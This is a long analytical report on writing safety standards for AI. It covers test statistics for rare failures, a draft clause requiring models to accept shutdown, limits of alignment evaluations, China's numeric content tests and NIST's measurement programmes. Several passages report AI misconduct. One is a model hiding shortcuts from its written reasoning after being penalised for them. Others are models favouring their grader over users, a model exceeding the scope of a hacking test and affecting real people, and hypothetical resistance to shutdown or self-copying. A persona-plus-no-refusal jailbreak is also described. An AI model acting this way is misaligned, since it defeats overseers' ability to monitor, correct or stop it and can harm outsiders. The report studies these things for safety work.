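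Three incidents in 141,000 transcripts is a rate of one in 47,000. Four in 9.2 million is one in 2.3 million, and four in 481 million is one in 120 million. None of these rates measures the model's propensity to break into computers, because most of the 481 million transcripts probably gave it no opportunity to do so. A clause that set a maximum rate without defining an opportunity would let the company choose which transcripts to count.

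Good behaviour in a test also fits more than one explanation. The model may be well aligned, it may be unable to do the bad thing, it may have recognized the test, or training may have taught it to satisfy whoever gives the marks. Repeating the test does not necessarily help. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is a schemer, and the model then passes 100 tests. If a schemer would slip up in any one test with probability q, and an honest model always passes, then

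P(schemer after 100 passes) = 0.1(1 − q)¹⁰⁰ / (0.1(1 − q)¹⁰⁰ + 0.9)

With q at 5%, the probability falls to about 0.07%. With q at 0.1%, it falls only to 9.1%, and with q at zero it stays at 10% however many tests the model passes. How much passing every test lowers the probability therefore depends almost entirely on q, which has no accepted estimate.

### Testing a shutdown clause

In September 2026, Microsoft published a 37-page draft code of conduct to guide the development of its models from 2027 (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). The draft requires models to accept shutdown and to fail a task rather than work around the rules (THE Journal, 2026, *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*). Microsoft can leave the details to its own engineers, but a standards committee that wrote "the model shall accept shutdown"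 would have to specify what that means, because different companies and laboratories would apply the clause.

A standard that requires a model to accept shutdown would first have to specify the situations in which the model is tested. The test needs forged orders as well as real ones, because a model that stopped for anyone would be easy to sabotage. The clause also needs a time limit or a definition of a safe stopping point. If the order arrives while the model is moving a hospital's records to a new server, stopping at once could do more damage than finishing the step. The committee must also decide whether the order covers other agents that the model has started, and whether the model may object. A model that calls the order a mistake has arguably still accepted shutdown if it then stops, but not if it argues for ten minutes first.

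The committee must next set an acceptable failure rate. A short delay and an attempt to disable the switch are both failures, but they should hardly be averaged together. Yu and colleagues found that 79% of the safety benchmarks they reviewed relied mainly or only on pass-or-fail proportions, whereas engineers of safety-critical equipment set target probabilities for dangerous failures. The committee might allow harmless delays after 1% of stop orders and dangerous resistance after one in 10,000. A company that gave its agents a million stop orders a day could then still expect up to 100 dangerous failures a day.

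By the rule of three, a laboratory would need to test about 30,000 orders without a dangerous failure to support a limit of one such failure in 10,000. At $10 a run, roughly what AISI's cyber tests cost, that comes to $300,000. A leading company can easily afford this, but writing 30,000 unrelated situations is harder.

Showing compliance is the easiest part of a shutdown requirement. The laboratory can put the agent in a simulated workplace, order it to shut down and check the logs to see whether it stopped. This makes shutdown a better candidate for a standard than honesty or scheming, where someone has to judge what the model was trying to do.

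A clause that survives these questions might read: "In each of 3,000 varied simulated jobs, the agent stops within ten seconds of an authenticated order." A laboratory could check that, and a test with no failures would put the failure rate for jobs of that kind below about 0.1%, though it would not show that the model complies with shutdown orders in general.

The committee could also move the requirement from the model to the system around it, so that an operator must be able to cut off the agent's computing and network access within ten seconds whatever the agent does. Engineers could test this by replacing the model with a simple program that ignores every order. The model's disposition would then matter less, but it would still matter if the model could copy itself elsewhere before the order came, so the company would also have to test for that capability.

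### What current methods can detect

Evaluators often read the reasoning a model writes before it answers to try to learn why it did something. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, 2026) describes how this can mislead them. During one training run, the company used a penalty for taking shortcuts and accidentally applied it to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

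An inspector who counted only admissions would have recorded a large improvement. Google cites the case as an example of why it does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning. A standard that capped the number of suspicious remarks would give every company a reason to impose such penalties, so the written reasoning is more useful as evidence when certification does not depend on it.

A model that wants to help its users and a model that wants high marks from its grader usually behave the same way, because graders reward helpful answers, so ordinary tests don't distinguish them. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark et al., 2026) presents a way to tell them apart. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, took versions of OpenAI's o3 from several stages of one training run, taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or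 developers another, and observed which it followed. Later versions were more likely to follow the grader.

This comes closer to measuring a motive than counting bad actions does. However, it compares versions and provides no obvious pass mark. The run included no safety training, so the result does not show how strongly a released model seeks reward. A laboratory would also need enough access to teach the model new beliefs, and would have to check that the model had adopted them.

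The broadest attempt so far to assess a company's models is Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, which argues in eight claims that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models is low. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that this rating rose from "very low" in February. In METR's October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk had been low in July. They attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities and gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

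They also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions.

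The METR reviewers' agreement is therefore little evidence that the models were aligned. It rests mostly on what the models could not do, and such reassurance weakens as models improve. Anthropic acknowledges a related problem among its limitations, that capabilities and propensities might change suddenly with scale.

### The case against a pass mark for alignment

These results support an argument that nobody can yet write a performance standard for alignment:

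1. A performance standard needs a test whose result is good evidence for the property it names.
2. For alignment, that property includes behaviour in rare, high-stakes situations outside the test.
3. Evaluators cannot observe enough of those situations, so they have to infer the behaviour from tests.
4. The inference is sound only if models that would misbehave in those situations also tend to fail the tests, and nobody has shown this.
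5. Without that evidence, a pass mark rewards any method of passing, including training that hides the problem.

The first premise follows from the purpose of a performance standard. The third is true of catastrophes but less true of ordinary misconduct, since companies have hundreds of millions of transcripts to search. The fifth describes a risk rather than a certainty, though Google's accident shows it can happen unintentionally.

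The argument depends most on the fourth premise, which Cotra (2026) supports in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. Cotra, who works at METR, writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that it is hard to tell whether training just taught models to game the alignment benchmarks. Researchers could collect some of the missing evidence by deliberately training models with hidden flaws and checking whether the tests find them, which would give an estimate of q for those flaws. But planted flaws may be easier to find than ones that arose by accident. Anthropic concludes from its experience with adversarially designed training only that severe, pervasive misalignment is "somewhat unlikely".

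The second premise is the one a committee can avoid. The argument doesn't apply to a clause that names only behaviour in a defined set of jobs, as the longer version of the shutdown clause does. It therefore rules out "the model shall be aligned" and "the model shall not scheme", but not every pass mark for good behaviour. Nor does it prevent a test from showing that a model has failed. A model that resists an authentic stop order in a well-built test has broken the clause, even if passing would have proved little.

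### What a standard could require instead

A process standard could require a company to test shutdown before each release, record every stop order that fails, and name someone with the authority to withdraw the model. An auditor can check all this without a measure of alignment, but may end up certifying only the paperwork. In May 2025, Anthropic first released models with classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons. The Next Web reports that the classifiers did not run on contractors' chats until April 2026. Before then, an auditor who read only the policy would have concluded that the safeguard was in place. The remedy is to make auditors sample the system's logs, which shows whether each control was running but not whether it is good enough.

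Failure criteria rely on one confirmed failure being stronger evidence than many passes. The standard lists forbidden acts, and a single confirmed case requires the company to report it, fix the cause or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a clear candidate. In nine of 43 runs of a hacking test, Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope and affected real people and organizations. The 95% interval for that rate is about 11% to 35%, but the imprecision hardly matters because the criterion would apply anywhere in that range.

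But a company that searches less will find fewer failures. Anthropic discovered its fourth break-in only because it was collecting transcripts to share with METR. A standard would therefore have to specify a minimum search, and ideally require testing it with known cases planted among the transcripts. Companies may also dispute what a failure means. In the earlier break-ins, the evaluators had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access. A critic quoted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) complains that Anthropic told Congress the faulty setup was to blame, not misaligned goals, a position it later retreated from. A criterion based on what the model did, regardless of motive, avoids most of that dispute, though it applies only after something has gone wrong.

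Limits tied to capability avoid the question of what the model is inclined to do. The company argues that a model below a certain level could not cause a catastrophe even if it tried, and it must add stronger containment for a model above that level. The argument about capability matches the METR reviewers' main reason for thinking the risk was low. The weak point is the threshold. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks*, criticized an early version of Anthropic's safety policy for setting quantitative thresholds without rigorous justification. She also warned that several models below a threshold might together exceed it, and that a company might place a model in too low a class.

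Something like the last problem may have occurred in 2026 with Anthropic's threshold for AI that automates research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from July's models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. If outside experts with extensive private data could say no more than "plausible", an ordinary certification body would struggle to give a yes or no. A committee could set the threshold lower to allow for doubt, but this would impose containment on models that don't need it. Once a model crosses the threshold, someone still has to show that the containment works.

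A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. It can combine test results, monitoring, limits on access and evidence about training without forcing them into one score. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) tried this approach in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* and concluded that the risk was very low but not fully negligible. Anthropic published the report with an internal review and a review by METR. METR later judged, in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, that the February 2026 report did not adequately support its conclusion.

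The difficulty is combining the evidence. Suppose four checks would each miss a misaligned model 30% of the time. If they fail independently, all four miss it 0.3⁴ of the time, or about 0.8%. If they all fail for the same reason, such as the model recognizing that it is being tested, all four miss it 30% of the time. Reviewers have to judge which case is closer, so two competent teams could reach opposite verdicts from the same evidence.

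The choice of reviewers therefore matters. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR has too few staff, is too close to the company socially, and has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Its criticism of the February report suggests that these ties do not silence it, but criticism alone does not stop a release. A regulator could set rules on conflicts of interest and give reviewers the power to block a release, although it might then have trouble finding enough experts who meet the rules.

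A standard could require companies to publish their tests, settings, results and known failures without setting an acceptable result. Outsiders could then check both the company and its reviewers. Cotra thinks companies have to disclose this information before their safety cases can be verified, because their current claims are too imprecise to confirm or refute. Publication would also let competitors copy methods that work, and bring in scientists who don't profit from faster development.

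Companies disclose selectively when they have a choice. According to *The perilous state of frontier AI*, Stanford's 2026 AI Index found that leading companies consistently report capability benchmarks but leave most safety benchmarks blank. A required list of tests would fill those gaps, but it would do less about evidence that companies consider confidential. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations, so readers had good reason to want to see it.

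Redaction is not always so extensive. In METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, the evaluators could say that they had omitted nothing important to their conclusions except where noted. A standard could at least guarantee evaluators the right METR had in both cases, to state whether a company removed evidence and whether the conclusions depended on it. Readers would then know how much they were taking on trust.

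## China's numeric tests for generative AI

China has had numerical pass marks for generative AI since February 2024. The tests check whether a service's answers contain any of 31 kinds of unwanted content, a narrower task that avoids the problem of measuring alignment.

### From technical document to national standard

The pass marks first appeared in TC260-003, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), a technical document from TC260, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards. Its successor, the State Administration for Market Regulation's GB/T 45654-2025, is a national standard with the same title that took effect on 1 November 2025. The Chinese word *anquan* in both titles can mean safety or security.

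Neither text is legally binding, and the T in GB/T marks a standard as recommended. Their force comes from the Interim Measures of July 2023, a binding regulation. Article 17 requires providers to assess the security of any generative AI service that could influence public opinion or mobilize people, and to file the service with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. TC260-003 tells providers to follow its test methods when they file and to submit the results.

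Bit Wise's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* describes the filing process, based on interviews with Chinese lawyers in 2024. The provider submits its own assessment, its list of blocked keywords and its test questions, and gives officials accounts to try the model before launch. If the officials are not satisfied with the answers, the provider adjusts the model and tries again, sometimes for several rounds. A company can therefore pass every test in the standard and still be unable to launch. Scholars disagree about whether this process is a registration or a licence.

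The regulator publishes only successful filings, so outsiders cannot calculate a failure rate. It had accepted 190 models by August 2024. *Benchmarking LLM Compliance with China's AI-Generated Content Regulations* (Cui, Fang and colleagues, 2026) gives a total of 663 for December 2025.

The 2025 standard drops two of the earlier document's more restrictive clauses. One required providers who build on another company's model to use only models filed with the regulator, and the other required providers to assess the supply chain for their chips. The standard also adds checks for backdoors (hidden triggers in a model) and rules for models that run on users' own devices.

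The drafters also changed which parts of the standard are binding. The main text now requires a 90% pass mark for content, but the test method and the list of risks are in appendices marked "for reference", so they are only suggestions. In 2024 the list of risks was a normative part of the document.

### The pass marks

The table compares the numbers in the two texts. All sample sizes are minimums.

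| What the provider checks | TC260-003 (2024) | GB/T 45654-2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Each source of training data | Not used if over 5% is illegal or "unhealthy" | Same |
| Training data, by hand | 4,000 items from all the data, 96% acceptable | 4,000 items from each type of data, such as text or images, 96% acceptable |
| Training data, by software | 10% of all the data, 98% acceptable | 10% of each type, 98% acceptable |
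| List of keywords | 10,000, updated weekly | Same |
| Bank of content questions | 2,000, updated monthly | Same |
| Answers to content questions, by hand | 1,000 questions, 90% acceptable | Same |
| Answers to content questions, by software | 1,000 with keywords and 1,000 with a classifier, 90% acceptable in each | 1,000 with keywords, classifiers or similar tools, 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 from a bank of 500, at least 95% refused | Same |
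| Questions the model should answer | 300 from a bank of 500, at most 5% refused | Same |

An answer to a content question is acceptable if it contains none of the 31 risks. Together, the last two tests prevent a model from passing by refusing everything. The questions a model should answer cover topics such as Chinese history, ethnicity and religious belief.

The question bank must contain at least 2,000 questions, but a provider need only test 1,000 of them by each method. Press reports sometimes misdescribe this as a 2,000-question exam, as Telecomlive's *How specialised agencies are helping AI companies* does.

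Other requirements have no numeric test, and in this respect the text is a process standard. For example, providers must take technical measures to make answers more accurate and reliable, but the suggested check is only whether their technical documents describe such measures.

### How much depends on chance

The content test uses simple acceptance, so 900 acceptable answers out of 1,000 are enough. At a true rate of 90%, the standard error is

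√(0.9 × 0.1 / 1,000) ≈ 0.0095

or just under one percentage point. If the questions are unrelated and the grader makes no mistakes, the chances of passing are as follows.

| True share of acceptable answers | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 88% | 3% |
| 89% | 17% |
| 90% | 53% |
| 91% | 88% |
| 92% | 99% |

The test therefore separates services fairly well unless they are within a percentage point or two of the limit. It would be less reliable if many questions were variants of one another. With ten variants of each question and a correlation of 0.2 between their results, the 88% service would pass about 13% of the time.

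The refusal tests are less precise because they use only 300 questions. A model that refuses 93% of the questions it should refuse has about a 10% chance of meeting the 95% requirement. Bit Wise, in *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, reports that NetEase, a technology company that sells compliance services, advises developers to show a refusal rate of at least 97%, since provincial regulators often demand more than the standard does. Guarded acceptance at 95% confidence would give nearly the same figure:

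0.95 + 1.645 × √(0.95 × 0.05 / 300) ≈ 0.971

NetEase probably based its advice on experience with officials rather than on this formula, but the extra two points do protect against a lucky sample.

### Who writes and grades the questions

Sampling error matters less than the freedom providers have in designing the test. They write the questions, draw the sample and grade the answers themselves, or hire an agency of their choice to do it. Industry insiders told Bit Wise that almost nobody hired one. TC260-003 required senior managers, including the company's legal representative, to sign an in-house assessment. This requirement may discourage fraud, but a company can still write easy questions.

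The 2025 standard also suggests using a bank of risky questions to improve the model during training, but does not require the final test to use different questions. A provider could therefore train a model on the same questions used to test it. The standard also does not limit how many random samples a provider may draw before reporting a result.

Grading can matter much more than the sample. Cui and colleagues had three legal experts label 249 questions and compared the majority verdict with those of model judges. A single judge, GPT-5.4-nano, agreed with the experts 94.4% of the time but caught only 59.1% of the violations. The published figures imply that there were 22 violations, of which the judge missed 9, and that it wrongly flagged 5 of the 227 acceptable answers. With those error rates, a service whose true rate was 88% would on average score

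0.88 × (222 / 227) + 0.12 × (9 / 22) ≈ 0.91

Its chance of passing would rise from 3% to about 87%.

Three automated judges that had received feedback from legal experts caught 21 of the 22 violations, so providers can use software to grade much more accurately than this. The standard also requires a manual check, which a lenient automated judge cannot affect. But human graders also disagree. The three experts, who were independent of the companies whose models they assessed, had an agreement score of 0.61, where 1 is perfect.

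The regulator's own tests make up for some of these weaknesses, because the provider does not control the questions. The Financial Times, quoted in Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC, part 2*, described officials testing models with batches of questions, many about politics and President Xi Jinping. An employee of a Hangzhou company said a CAC team had come to its office to do the audit. There is no official account of what these tests contain, so outsiders cannot judge whether they are better than the providers' tests.

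### What the 31 risks cover

The standard groups the risks into five categories and sets a minimum number of questions for each risk. In a bank of 2,000 questions, these minimums leave 870 for the provider to allocate.

| Category | Risks | Minimum questions | Share of the bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of "core socialist values" | 8 | 400 | 20% |
| Discrimination | 9 | 450 | 22.5% |
| Commercial violations, such as breach of copyright | 5 | 100 | 5% |
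| Violations of other people's rights, such as privacy | 7 | 140 | 7% |
| Inaccurate or useless answers in sensitive services, such as medical advice | 2 | 40 | 2% |
| Provider's choice | – | 870 | 43.5% |

Three of the eight risks in the first category are plainly political: inciting people to overthrow the socialist system; harming the country's security, interests or image; and promoting separatism or undermining national unity. The others include terrorism, ethnic hatred, violence and pornography, which many countries restrict. "False and harmful information" could also be political, depending on who decides what is false.

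Bit Wise concludes that political control is the core of the standard. The keyword list and the questions to refuse have to cover only the first two categories. The minimum numbers of questions also give political content more weight. A model that failed every question on core socialist values could score at most 80%, while one that failed every question on personal rights and sensitive services could score 91% if the bank contained the minimum number of those questions and the model answered everything else acceptably.

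The provider's choice of the other 870 questions can also decide the result. Suppose a model gives acceptable answers to 85% of questions in the first two categories and 95% in the other three. If the provider puts all 870 questions in the first two, the expected score is 86.4%, and the model almost certainly fails. If it puts them all in the other three, the expected score is 90.8%, and the model will probably pass. Every violation counts the same, so an insult about someone's job lowers the score as much as an incitement to terrorism.

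The 2025 standard contains almost nothing about dangerous capabilities or loss of control. It omits a passage in TC260-003 that told providers to pay attention to AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and to the use of AI for writing malware or making biological or chemical weapons. TC260-003 set no test for any of these. Under the 2025 standard, instructions for a weapon might still count as a violation, for example as endangering someone's health. But nothing in the standard measures what a model can do with tools and time, or whether it accepts shutdown.

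*How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which TC260 and China's computer emergency response centre published in September 2025. The non-binding framework discusses risks from weapons of mass destruction and loss of human control, and suggests countermeasures such as circuit breakers for extreme situations. Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn such guidance into standards faster than the US does, but they consider measurement science immature in China and elsewhere.

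Other Chinese bodies also run tests. CAICT, a government research institute, graded 15 models from three companies in July 2025. According to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, the institute rated two as high risk, nine as medium, three as low and one as "controllable", but most of its reported results are anonymous. Chen (2026) reported in July, in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*, that Chinese authorities had also started building a safety benchmark that addresses data leaks and hallucinations.

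### How models score and companies prepare

Cui and colleagues tested 20 models on 2,303 questions in Chinese. Of these, 2,100 came from a public test suite by Fudan University and the China Electronics Standardization Institute, which both helped to draft the standard. The team wrote the other 203 questions, about China's constitution. These are some of the results:

| Model | Developer's country | Acceptable answers |
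|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 | US | 98.3% |
| Qwen3 | China | 98.0% |
| Kimi K2 | China | 96.8% |
| GPT-5.1 | US | 95.7% |
| GLM-4.7 | China | 91.6% |
| DeepSeek 7B | China | 86.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | US | 84.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | US | 76.0% |
| Yi 34B | China | 73.2% |

Five of the 11 non-Chinese models reached the threshold, although their developers had little reason to train them for Chinese rules. The gap between Chinese and other models was widest on the constitution and core socialist values and narrow on commercial violations. A good score therefore seems to reflect ordinary caution as well as political training. Some models scored well largely by refusing sensitive questions.

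The standard does not require providers to test whether users can get around a model's safeguards. Cui and colleagues tested this by giving models a dangerous persona and then telling them not to refuse. The average for Chinese models fell from 97.0% to 90.6%, and that of the other models from 88.6% to 61.4%. A service could pass comfortably on plain questions but come close to the limit when these two instructions are added.

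Other researchers have built their own question banks from the same list of risks. *CHiSafetyBench* (2024) covered ten Chinese models. *Towards Understanding the Safety Boundaries of DeepSeek Models* (2025) used 3,100 test cases in Chinese and English, plus a version with common attacks. Running all these banks on the same models would show whether a 90% score means the same thing on each.

Companies prepare for the regulator's tests. NetEase recommends a bank of 5,000 to 10,000 questions instead of 2,000. According to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Telecomlive, specialized agencies now help companies train their chatbots to pass them. The training may make the chatbots' answers more acceptable to the regulator in ordinary use, or only on the kinds of questions the agencies expect.

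The rules on training data may be easier to evade. Chinese lawyers told Bit Wise that some of these rules are hard to enforce, and an anonymous technology worker in Beijing suggested that companies could use forbidden data and hide it.

### A workable start or false precision

The standard has several strengths. It gives companies concrete targets that hundreds of services have been able to work with. It limits both harmful answers and needless refusals, and providers are expected to update their test questions every month. TC260 and its partners turned a technical document into a national standard in 14 months, removing clauses in the process. Sheehan and Singer say China's AI policy community sees standards and model evaluations as tools it can revise often without burdensome new regulation.

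There is also some evidence that users benefit. According to Wall Street Journal text reposted in Slashdot's *China Is Worried AI Threatens Party Rule*, outside researchers found that Chinese chatbots were often safer by some metrics, with less violence and pornography and less risk of steering people toward self-harm. The standard may have contributed, but so may the regulator's own tests, the filters on live services and the companies' other training.

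Critics can answer that the numbers are precise but not valid. Neither text explains why the limit is 90% rather than 80% or 99%, or how the score relates to harm in real use. The revision changed none of the pass marks, so the drafters have not yet shown that they will adjust them as evidence comes in. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) argues that validity matters more when safety scores are used for compliance, and by that standard a score that depends on how the provider fills 870 questions is weak evidence.

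The criticism is convincing about the providers' scores but less so about the whole system, at least on political content. The regulator itself decides what political content is acceptable, so officials can read a model's answers and see whether the provider's score was misleading. They cannot check scores on biological weapons this way, because reading an answer does not show whether it would help a novice in a laboratory. The Chinese pass marks are therefore a poor precedent for numerical limits on dangerous capabilities.

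The CAC could check whether the providers' scores are valid with little extra work. It should have both the provider's own assessment and the official test result for each model it has tested. If models with higher reported scores also did better in the official tests, the reported scores would be useful evidence. If not, the CAC could set the mix of questions or supply the questions itself.

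## NIST and the AI safety institutes as measurement bodies

NIST and the government AI institutes have worked mainly on the tests and left others to decide what result is good enough, whereas China's regulators went straight to setting pass marks. Metrologists usually divide the work as NIST and the institutes have. For example, NIST maintains the US standard for the kilogram, while inspectors decide whether a shop scale passes. But for AI, most of the functions of a metrology institute are missing or only partly in place.

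### What a metrology institute does

| Function | In physical measurement | Closest AI counterpart in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Units | NIST maintains the national standard of mass | None |
| Reference materials | Laboratories buy samples of known composition to check their instruments | Partial: public benchmarks and test data that NIST keeps secret, but no model with a certified score |
| Calibration | State laboratories compare their weights with NIST's | No service, though evaluators can check model judges against human graders |
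| Comparisons between laboratories | Several laboratories measure the same item | Partial: the International Network's three joint exercises |
| Support for accreditation | NIST's accreditation programme, NVLAP, assesses whether laboratories are competent | Apparently none for safety evaluators, but a proposal from September 2026 |

The gaps are connected because laboratories calibrate their instruments against a reference and accreditors check those calibrations. Neither can do much of this work until someone supplies the reference.

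According to NIST's *SI measurement and evaluation*, the agency began testing fingerprint-matching systems in the late 1960s and has since run hundreds of evaluations of thousands of AI systems. ("SI" is short for super intelligence, the Trump administration's new name for AI.) Most of these evaluations measured accuracy and robustness. A fingerprint test has a known answer, because two prints either come from the same finger or they don't. Despite this experience, NIST is still investigating how to measure bias, interpretability and transparency, among other properties.

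### What could stand in for a unit

A 1 kg weight has the same mass on every laboratory's scale, but a model that scores 80% on a test would score lower if the questions were harder. It is also not twice as capable as a model that scores 40%.

The statistical method that CAISI applied to 22 language models comes closer to a real scale, because it separates a model's ability from the difficulty of the questions. But it does not fix the zero. Adding the same number c to every ability and every difficulty changes no prediction:

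ln(P / (1 − P)) = (ability + c) − (difficulty + c) = ability − difficulty

Somebody has to choose the zero point of a scale for test results, just as zero on the Celsius scale was set at the freezing point of water. An institute could supply anchor questions for every laboratory to include in its tests. Two laboratories could then put their results on one scale even if the rest of their questions differed.

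Anchor questions stop working when they leak. If they all have a difficulty of 0, a model with an ability of 0 gets half of them right. If it has memorized the answers to a fifth of them, its score rises to 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 60%, and its apparent ability rises to ln(0.6 / 0.4) ≈ 0.41. The scale also assumes that one number can describe a model's ability, but safety benchmarks with similar aims often rank models differently.

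Time horizons have a standard unit, hours of human work, but METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR scored cheating.

Steel hardness testing is a more hopeful precedent. In a common test, a machine presses a diamond cone into the metal with a set force, and the depth of the dent determines the hardness number. The procedure defines the quantity, and laboratories check their machines on steel blocks of certified hardness. An AI equivalent would be a written test procedure and a model with fixed, public weights, which would be easier to copy exactly than a steel block.

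In the Network's pilot, for example, Singapore's institute first scored Llama 3.1 405B at 89.9% on school mathematics, then found the fault after comparing results with the British and American institutes. If an institute had certified a score for that model and procedure, say 96% ± 1.5 percentage points, Singapore could have spotted the problem alone.

A frozen model would be a limited reference, though. If the model would have failed a task anyway, its score won't reveal that a tool in the task is broken, so an old model cannot check a test meant for much stronger ones. Reproducing the certified score would also show only that a laboratory had followed the procedure correctly, not that the procedure measured anything relevant to safety.

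### What NIST's programmes measure

NIST calls its work on checking AI systems TEVV, for test, evaluation, validation and verification. The main programmes and documents differ in what they measure and how far along they are.

| Programme or document | What it covers | Output and status |
|---|---|---|
| AI Risk Management Framework, Measure function | Risks that an organization identifies in its own systems | Voluntary guidance from 2023, under revision |
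| ARIA | How applications behave when people use them | Pilot report in November 2025, planning manual in September 2026 |
| AI 800-2 | Automated benchmarks of language models | Draft practices, January 2026 |
| AI 800-3 | Uncertainty in benchmark scores | Report, 2026 |
| AI 800-4 | Monitoring after deployment | Published by March 2026 |
| "Zero draft" on TEVV | Testing methods for a future standard | Outline, 2025 |
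| AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) | Performance on data that developers have not seen | Leaderboard, launched in July 2026 |
| AI 200-2 | Assessments that organizations design for themselves | Draft method, August 2026 |
| SP 2400-801 | Uplift | Draft practices, November 2026 |

Under the Measure function, organizations should choose metrics, test their systems for properties such as safety and robustness, track risks over time and check whether the measurements are working. They should also document risks they cannot measure. Documenting these risks is honest when methods are immature, but an organization can comply without learning how large the risks are.

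ARIA (Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI) goes beyond benchmark questions. NIST reports that five organizations submitted seven applications to the pilot. Evaluators tested them in three scenarios (TV Spoilers, Meal Planner and Pathfinder) and at three levels (model testing, red-teaming and field testing). They then annotated the conversations and collected questionnaires from the testers.

NIST summarizes such results in a Contextual Robustness Index, which is meant to show how well an application maintains its performance across real contexts and different user expectations. The index uses a measurement tree, described in *Branching Out* (2025), in which each node summarizes the ones below it. Suppose an application scores 0.9 on benchmarks, 0.7 with expert annotators and 0.2 with users. Averaging these scores gives 0.6, while taking the lowest gives 0.2. The tree keeps the individual scores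 visible, so a reader can see the low user score behind the 0.6, but whoever builds the tree still has to choose which rule to use.

In the ARIA pilot, evaluators did not decide which results counted as evidence of which property until after testing. NIST notes that future evaluations can make that decision at the design stage, which would leave less room to choose an interpretation to fit the data. NIST's *ARIA Program Overview* rules out using ARIA for oversight, reporting or certification.

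The AI 800 series is closer to what a standards committee needs. AI 800-2 covers how to choose benchmarks, run them and report the results. NIST took comments on the draft until 31 March 2026 but does not appear to have published a final version, and the Network's July guidance still links to the draft. Researchers at Princeton University noted that the draft focuses on capabilities, although NIST's risk framework treats validity and reliability as the basis for every other trustworthy property. AI 800-4 covers the period after a system's release, which Keller and colleagues say evaluators often neglect. They list as an open question how well tests before release predict a system's risks and effects afterwards.

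NIST's zero drafts are meant to speed up standardization. NIST writes as complete a draft standard as it can, collects comments, then hands it to a private-sector committee. Its outline on testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV) lists INCITS/AI as the recipient. NIST first offered four topics but is drafting only two, TEVV and documentation. According to NIST, the draft on public documentation came out in July 2026, while the published TEVV text is still an outline. The EU also finished its quality management standard before those on accuracy and robustness. It is easier to agree on what a company should write down than on how to test its system, though two cases are weak evidence that measurement problems caused the delay.

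AI 200-2 introduces the TEVV-Athlon, NIST's four-stage method for building an assessment around an organization's own goals. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) describes a set of "events" and "tools" that produce data on the concepts of interest. The method's flexibility helps a hospital and a bank that want different things from AI. But if each designs its own assessment, nobody can compare their results, so a standard would have to specify many of the choices the method leaves open.

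AITE is the programme most like a traditional metrology service. NIST holds the test data, applies the same metrics to every model and publishes scores with their uncertainty. In its road map, NIST (2026) describes two ways to take part. Data providers contribute an unpublished dataset and a task, and learn how leading models perform on it. Model providers submit a model and learn how it compares with others. The road map has four phases:

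1. accept a very limited number of outside tests and models, to work out the procedures
2. accept a small number more, with a wider variety of tasks and methods
3. scale up to large numbers of tests and models
4. keep growing and adapt to new needs.

NIST launched AITE with three tests and results from one model, though it hopes eventually to offer hundreds of tasks. ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* (2026) reports that the first tasks involve analysing images for quantum science, genomics and public safety. None of these tests dangerous capability, and PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that NIST warned against reading too much into early results. AITE is a testing service rather than a reference material, because a laboratory cannot obtain the secret data to check its own methods.

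NIST's latest draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), covers the property most relevant to a clause on biological weapons. NIST released it on 24 November and is taking comments until 22 February 2027. Two weeks earlier, NIST (2026) released a draft vocabulary of attacks on AI systems and defences against them, intended as a common language for later standards. A committee writing about uplift will also need agreed terms, because researchers use the word in at least two senses.

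### How the institutes changed

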